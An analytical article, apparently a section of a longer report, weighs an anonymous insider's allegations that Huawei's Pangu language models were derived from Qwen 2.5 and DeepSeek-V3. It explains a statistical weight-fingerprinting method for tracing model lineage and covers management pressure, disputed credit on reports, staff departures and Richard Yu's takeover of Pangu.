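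Zhang and Goldstein's method addresses that objection more directly. It starts with the embedding table, whose rows each hold 5,120 numbers in both Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B. The order of these numbers is arbitrary. If engineers shuffled the columns and rearranged the rest of the model to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason for two models trained from different random weights to end up with the same order, even if they share an architecture and training data. A derived model inherits its parent's order, and further training is unlikely to change it because reordering doesn't improve the model's predictions.

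To look for a shared arrangement, the method takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and finds the rotation that best maps one embedding table onto the other. For a close relative, this rotation is nearly "no rotation", or a simple reshuffling of columns. The method finds the reshuffling that fits best and measures the fit with a number *c*, which can be no larger than the width *n*. The probability of such a fit between unrelated models is at most roughly

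$$p \approx n! \times e^{-c^2/2}$$

where *n*! is the number of possible reshufflings and corrects for having picked the best one. With a width of 5,120, the result becomes significant once *c* passes about 280, only 5% or so of its maximum. Real relatives often score far higher, which is why the method can produce probabilities with thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

Several control experiments support the method. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets, and found matches only between models with the same starting weights. They also found no significant match between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a model from another Chinese company with a very similar architecture. Finally, they discarded the embedding table of a small Qwen model and retrained the model with a different tokenizer. After about 5 billion tokens of training,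 the method matched all 896 columns to the original. Pangu's separate tokenizer therefore need not prevent a reliable comparison.

Zhang published the first version of the paper alone in August 2025. It tested Pangu Pro MoE against Qwen 2.5 14B and concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights. The more cautious 2026 version, written with Goldstein, includes Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models but lists it as a model "of unclear origin" and warns that the method is not designed to make direct accusations.

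Zhang's result is the strongest public evidence for any of the author's three main accusations, because the method tests for inherited weights and not just a general resemblance. The tiny probabilities rule out chance if unrelated models behave as the theory assumes, but they do not show who did the copying or how. The method also cannot yet distinguish direct descent from a more distant relationship, so Pangu Pro MoE could have come from a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B. Copying in the other direction is very unlikely, because Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, months before Huawei presented Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei is not known to have responded to Zhang's finding.

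### The two 718B models

The last accusation concerns a much larger model. DeepSeek released the 671-billion-parameter V3 in December 2024, a month before R1. The author writes that Huawei came under pressure to respond and began work on a 718B MoE model whose dimensions imitated DeepSeek's. Two groups then allegedly built different models of this size.

According to the author, the small model lab loaded DeepSeek-V3's weights, froze them and trained from there. Training doesn't change frozen weights, so it would have changed only the parts the lab added. The training job supposedly still loaded its weights from a folder named "deepseekv3". Meanwhile, members of the core team trained another 718B model from scratch and ran into repeated problems. The author says managers would have cancelled it if the team leader had not insisted on continuing.

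Huawei presented a 718B model called Pangu Ultra MoE in May 2025. It later released the weights as openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B and said it had trained the model from scratch on Ascend chips. If so, the released model is the core team's version, which the post's author defends. But the author uses neither public name, so the post alone cannot confirm the connection.

The public model closely follows DeepSeek-V3's design. Both have 61 layers and 256 routed experts in each MoE layer, but Pangu's width is 7,680 and DeepSeek's is 7,168. Changing only the width of DeepSeek-V3 to match Pangu's would give about 671 × 7,680 / 7,168 = 719 billion parameters, so the extra width accounts for almost all of the difference in size. This supports the author's remark about imitation, but it is weak evidence of where the weights came from, because engineers could widen DeepSeek's model or train a new one with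 the same dimensions.

No published comparison of the released weights with DeepSeek-V3's is known. Making one would not require a large computer, since Zhang and Goldstein's method can start with the embedding tables, which take up only a few gigabytes. The method can also handle models of different widths. A clear match would contradict Huawei's description and, if this is the core team's model, the author's defence of it. Finding no match would support the claim that Huawei can train such a model from scratch, but it would not clear the small model lab, whose alleged version may never have been released outside the company.

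Huawei could easily check that version if it still exists. Frozen weights don't change during training, so large parts of the model should exactly match DeepSeek-V3 unless someone altered them afterwards. The folder name is weaker evidence, because engineers also load a competitor's model to compare it with their own. A training log showing that the job started from those weights would be much stronger evidence.

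In September 2026, Huawei published the training code for openPangu-2.0, which lets outsiders study how it trains its newer models and perhaps reproduce parts of the process. But the code can start from either random weights or existing ones, so it doesn't show whether the disputed models were trained from scratch. To show that, Huawei would have to release those models' logs and saved copies from early in training.

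## The account of pressure, credit and departures

If the accusations are true, many people at Huawei knew where the models came from and did nothing effective about it. The author blames this on the way Huawei ran the Pangu project.

### Working in Suzhou

The author found that work on Pangu at Noah's Ark Lab, which was known for research, meant delivering products. The team supplied models to Huawei's phone assistant Xiaoyi, to Huawei Cloud and to the network equipment business, and regular meetings, reviews and progress reports filled the week. Engineers often had to apply for permission to run an experiment. Some rationing of chips was probably unavoidable. According to Huang, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer devices business and now also Pangu, said in June 2026 that most Ascend chips went to Chinese customers and that Huawei kept very few for itself.

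The project's field army and columns took their names from the Communist forces of the Chinese civil war, and managers ran the project in a similar spirit. They brought staff from several cities to Suzhou and issued "task orders" (任务令), each with a goal and a deadline. Staff lived in hotels, some in the outlying town of Luzhi, and worked Saturdays by default. Stays lasted at least a week, and some people could not go home to their families for a month or two.

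At rallies, staff shouted that Pangu would win and Huawei would win, and the author admits being deeply moved. Meanwhile, colleagues on Huawei's internal forum called Pangu worthless. Staff joked that they fought with the Communists' "millet and rifles" for an organisation that behaved like the Kuomintang, the party that lost the civil war and that many Chinese people associate with corruption and infighting.

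The author describes the Suzhou stays as personal experience, and long hours at Huawei are plausible. TechCentral (2019) carried an agency report about Hu Ling, a personnel officer at the 2012 Lab, the research organisation that includes Noah's Ark Lab. Hu posted an open letter on an internal message board criticising the overtime policy and alleging that executives were hiding how much extra work people did, but it was quickly deleted. The letter is almost six years older than the post, so it can't confirm anything about the Pangu team.

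### How a borrowed model could win

The author complains that people without expertise manage those who have it (外行领导内行). In this account, managers under pressure to catch up with Alibaba could see that a benchmark score had risen but could not judge how a team had raised it. A team that secretly started from a competitor's model would have better results sooner than one that trained its own. The first team would then receive awards and more computing power, while the second would have fewer resources and its best engineers would start looking for other jobs.

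The author compares this to bad money driving out good. When shops accept debased coins at the same value as sound ones, people spend the debased coins and keep the sound ones. The explanation is plausible, because something similar can happen when managers reward results but can't check the methods. But it assumes that the small model lab borrowed models, so it can't be evidence that the lab did.

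Huawei had rules that should have prevented this. Teams had to track each model's versions and its lineage, meaning which earlier model it came from. The author says these procedures badly slowed development, yet the small model lab "seemed" (似乎) never to have to follow them and took whatever computing power it wanted. The author wrote "seemed", and someone outside the lab would not necessarily have seen its paperwork. Huawei could check by looking up the lineage record for 135B V2. A missing record would support the claim that the lab did not have to follow the rules, and a record naming an older Pangu model could be compared with the training logs.

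The author gives two reasons why managers accepted the lab's results. At first they supposedly believed that the lab had invented a better algorithm. Later, according to the author, some senior managers learned the truth but ignored it because good results helped them too. Both could be true at different times. More technical knowledge might have kept managers from being misled at first, but those who benefited from the deception would still have had little reason to expose it.

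### The complaint that went nowhere

According to the post, members of the core language model team considered V2 a serious case of business fraud and wanted to report it to BCG, Huawei's internal conduct office. The author's claim that managers stopped them is based only on hearsay. The author states as fact that one senior manager later knew about V2, is less sure about two others, and doesn't explain how anyone learned what these managers knew.

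The claim that managers stopped a complaint to BCG is one of the most serious in the post because, if true, it means the lab's superiors covered up its misconduct. It is also one of the hardest to check. The author doesn't identify the managers or say whether anyone had already filed the complaint. If nobody had, BCG might have no record of it, and the evidence would have to come from the people involved or their messages. Even proof that a manager stopped the complaint would not fully establish a cover-up, since the manager might have believed that Alibaba's licence allowed the lab to use the model, or might have wanted the two teams to resolve the dispute themselves.

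The author says the episode disheartened several of the team's strongest engineers, and that people began to talk about leaving all the time.

### Data, code and names on reports

The author writes that the small model lab also took the core team's data and code, and asked the team to adapt the code so that the lab could run it with a single command. The team nicknamed the lab the "mouse-clicking lab". In a later note, the author says Wang Yunhe's group hardly took part in collecting or cleaning data. The author thinks the group therefore understood the data too poorly to believe it could train a good model from scratch, so it kept repackaging other people's models.

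The complaint is about who got the credit rather than the sharing itself. Teams in the same company would normally be expected to share data and code, and the core team benefited too by using the lab's tokenizer in Pangu Ultra.

The sharing also slightly weakens the case against Pangu Pro MoE. The author says that Pangu's data was poor at first but had improved greatly by the third generation. If the small model lab received that better data, it would have had a legitimate advantage that its earlier models lacked, which might explain some of the model's rapid progress. It probably doesn't explain how the model matched the core team's within days, since the core team's model presumably used similar data.

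The dispute over credit extended to the contributor lists in the technical reports. The author says that a limit on the number of names kept some technical contributors to Pangu Ultra off its report, while people who had made no technical contribution were listed, including some from the small model lab. This caused considerable resentment within the team. The author was particularly hurt because pride in the model had persuaded some colleagues to stay at Noah's Ark Lab.

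The published list of names can't show who did the work. Huawei could check it against records of who wrote the code, prepared the data and ran the training, although these may omit people who contributed ideas or advice. The complaint can't fairly apply to everyone from the small model lab, because whoever built the tokenizer made a technical contribution. The author may mean other members of the lab, but names none.

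The author was named on some Pangu reports and says they applied to have their name removed. They had not expected the lab to dare to release its models openly. They think other people listed on the reports either felt trapped or did not know what had happened.

### The engineers who left

The author says that former colleagues left for ByteDance's Seed team, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Kuaishou, which all develop AI models in China. One told the author that joining the laboratory was the shame of their technical career and that each further day there was a waste of life. Departing staff often post farewell messages on the internal forum, and the author asked some of the others whether they would use theirs to expose the situation. They replied that it would waste time and might make life worse for those who stayed.

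The author had often thought of leaving too, but worried about not being skilled enough and about the high turnover at internet companies. In the post, the author announces that they have finally decided to resign. It is not publicly known whether they did.

These departures are plausible, but the author gives no numbers or dates. Outsiders could verify some of them by checking whether people named on Pangu reports are also named on later papers from the five companies. That would show where they went but not why they left. An engineer might move to DeepSeek out of disgust with Huawei, or for better pay, more computing power or the chance to work on a more successful model.

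Li (2026), in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*, counts at least ten other specialists in AI, self-driving cars and chips who left Huawei to found startups over two to three years. Most of the people Li and 羊城晚报 name now work on robots or chips, and Wang and his co-founder are the only two either article places at Noah's Ark Lab. Huawei was clearly losing experienced people, but these articles do not test the post's claim that honest language-model engineers left for competitors because of the small model lab.

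Huawei has not publicly answered the claims about working conditions, authorship or the blocked complaint.

### Richard Yu takes over Pangu

In August 2025, a month after the post, Huawei Cloud abolished or merged dozens of departments and moved those working on Pangu into other units, according to 证券时报's *华为90后“盘古少帅”王云鹤开启创业，新公司天使轮估值达1亿美元*. Some outsiders thought Huawei was cutting Pangu, but Huawei Cloud said they had misunderstood and promised to invest more in it. The reorganisation seems unlikely to have been a response to the post, because it covered so much besides Pangu.

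Huawei put Yu in charge of Pangu just before the National Day holiday in early October. He had introduced the first Pangu models in 2021, when he headed Huawei Cloud. At Huawei's developer conference on 12 June 2026, he called the company a global pioneer of large models but admitted that "for all sorts of reasons" it had not done well, and said this should not have happened.

Digitimes' *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* presents the copying controversy as the turning point in Pangu's decline and says the market saw the 2025 reorganisation of Pangu's team as a sign that senior executives were dissatisfied. But the article dates the controversy to 2024, a year too early, so it is unreliable on how one event led to another. Executives could also have been dissatisfied with Pangu's performance without believing that anyone had copied a model.

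Yu's admission fits the author's account of a badly managed project that lost good engineers, but it fits other explanations equally well. Huang points out that Huawei first designed Pangu for industrial customers, while competition from 2023 increasingly favoured general-purpose models and tools for developers. Yu stressed the need for computing power, data and strong engineering, and used the conference to recruit AI specialists. He is not reported to have mentioned repackaging. Poor performance would be weak evidence of repackaging anyway, since a team would borrow a stronger model to improve its results.

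Yu also promised to make Pangu the best model in China and then in the world. The first major release after that promise was openPangu-2.0-Pro, on 31 July 2026. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) reports that Huawei trained it on about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Pangu Ultra. The model's technical report gives scores only for Huawei's two openPangu 2.0 models, so readers can't compare them directly with competitors' models. But Huawei released the weights, so outsiders can run their own tests.

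### Wang's departure

Wang was promoted to director of Noah's Ark Lab four months before the post. His promotion would be an example of the author's complaint about rewards if he got it because of repackaged models, but he also had a record that doesn't depend on Pangu. His team had developed GhostNet, an efficient neural network for phones and other small devices, which Huawei named one of its ten best inventions, and 证券时报 credits him with more than 70 papers at leading conferences and in journals.

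On 20 March 2026, Wang attended as the project's leader a Huawei event about the open release of Pangu. Eight days later he confirmed on social media that he was leaving, writing that after eight years he was reluctant to say goodbye. His startup, Jiyuan Lvdong (基元律动), registered on 8 April and develops AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. By June, investors had valued it at $100 million.

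DIGITIMES says Wang's departure revived interest in the copying controversy, but describes it as part of a wider movement of senior AI staff from large companies to startups. 证券时报 reports a common industry view that he left over technical direction and his own career plans, but names no one who knew his reasons. He stayed for almost nine months after the post, and Huawei still presented him as Pangu's leader in his final weeks. This makes an immediate dismissal over the accusations unlikely, though it does not rule out that Huawei privately lost confidence in him. Even if Huawei pushed him out, that would not show where any model's weights came from.

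Li and the item on 凤凰网 both report that Wang defended Pangu's use of open-source components in an intranet message and denied infringing anyone's intellectual property. Their accounts appeared on the same day and are so similar that they may share a source. As reported, the message is about whether Huawei had the right to use the components, and does not cover what the small model lab told managers about the origin of its models.
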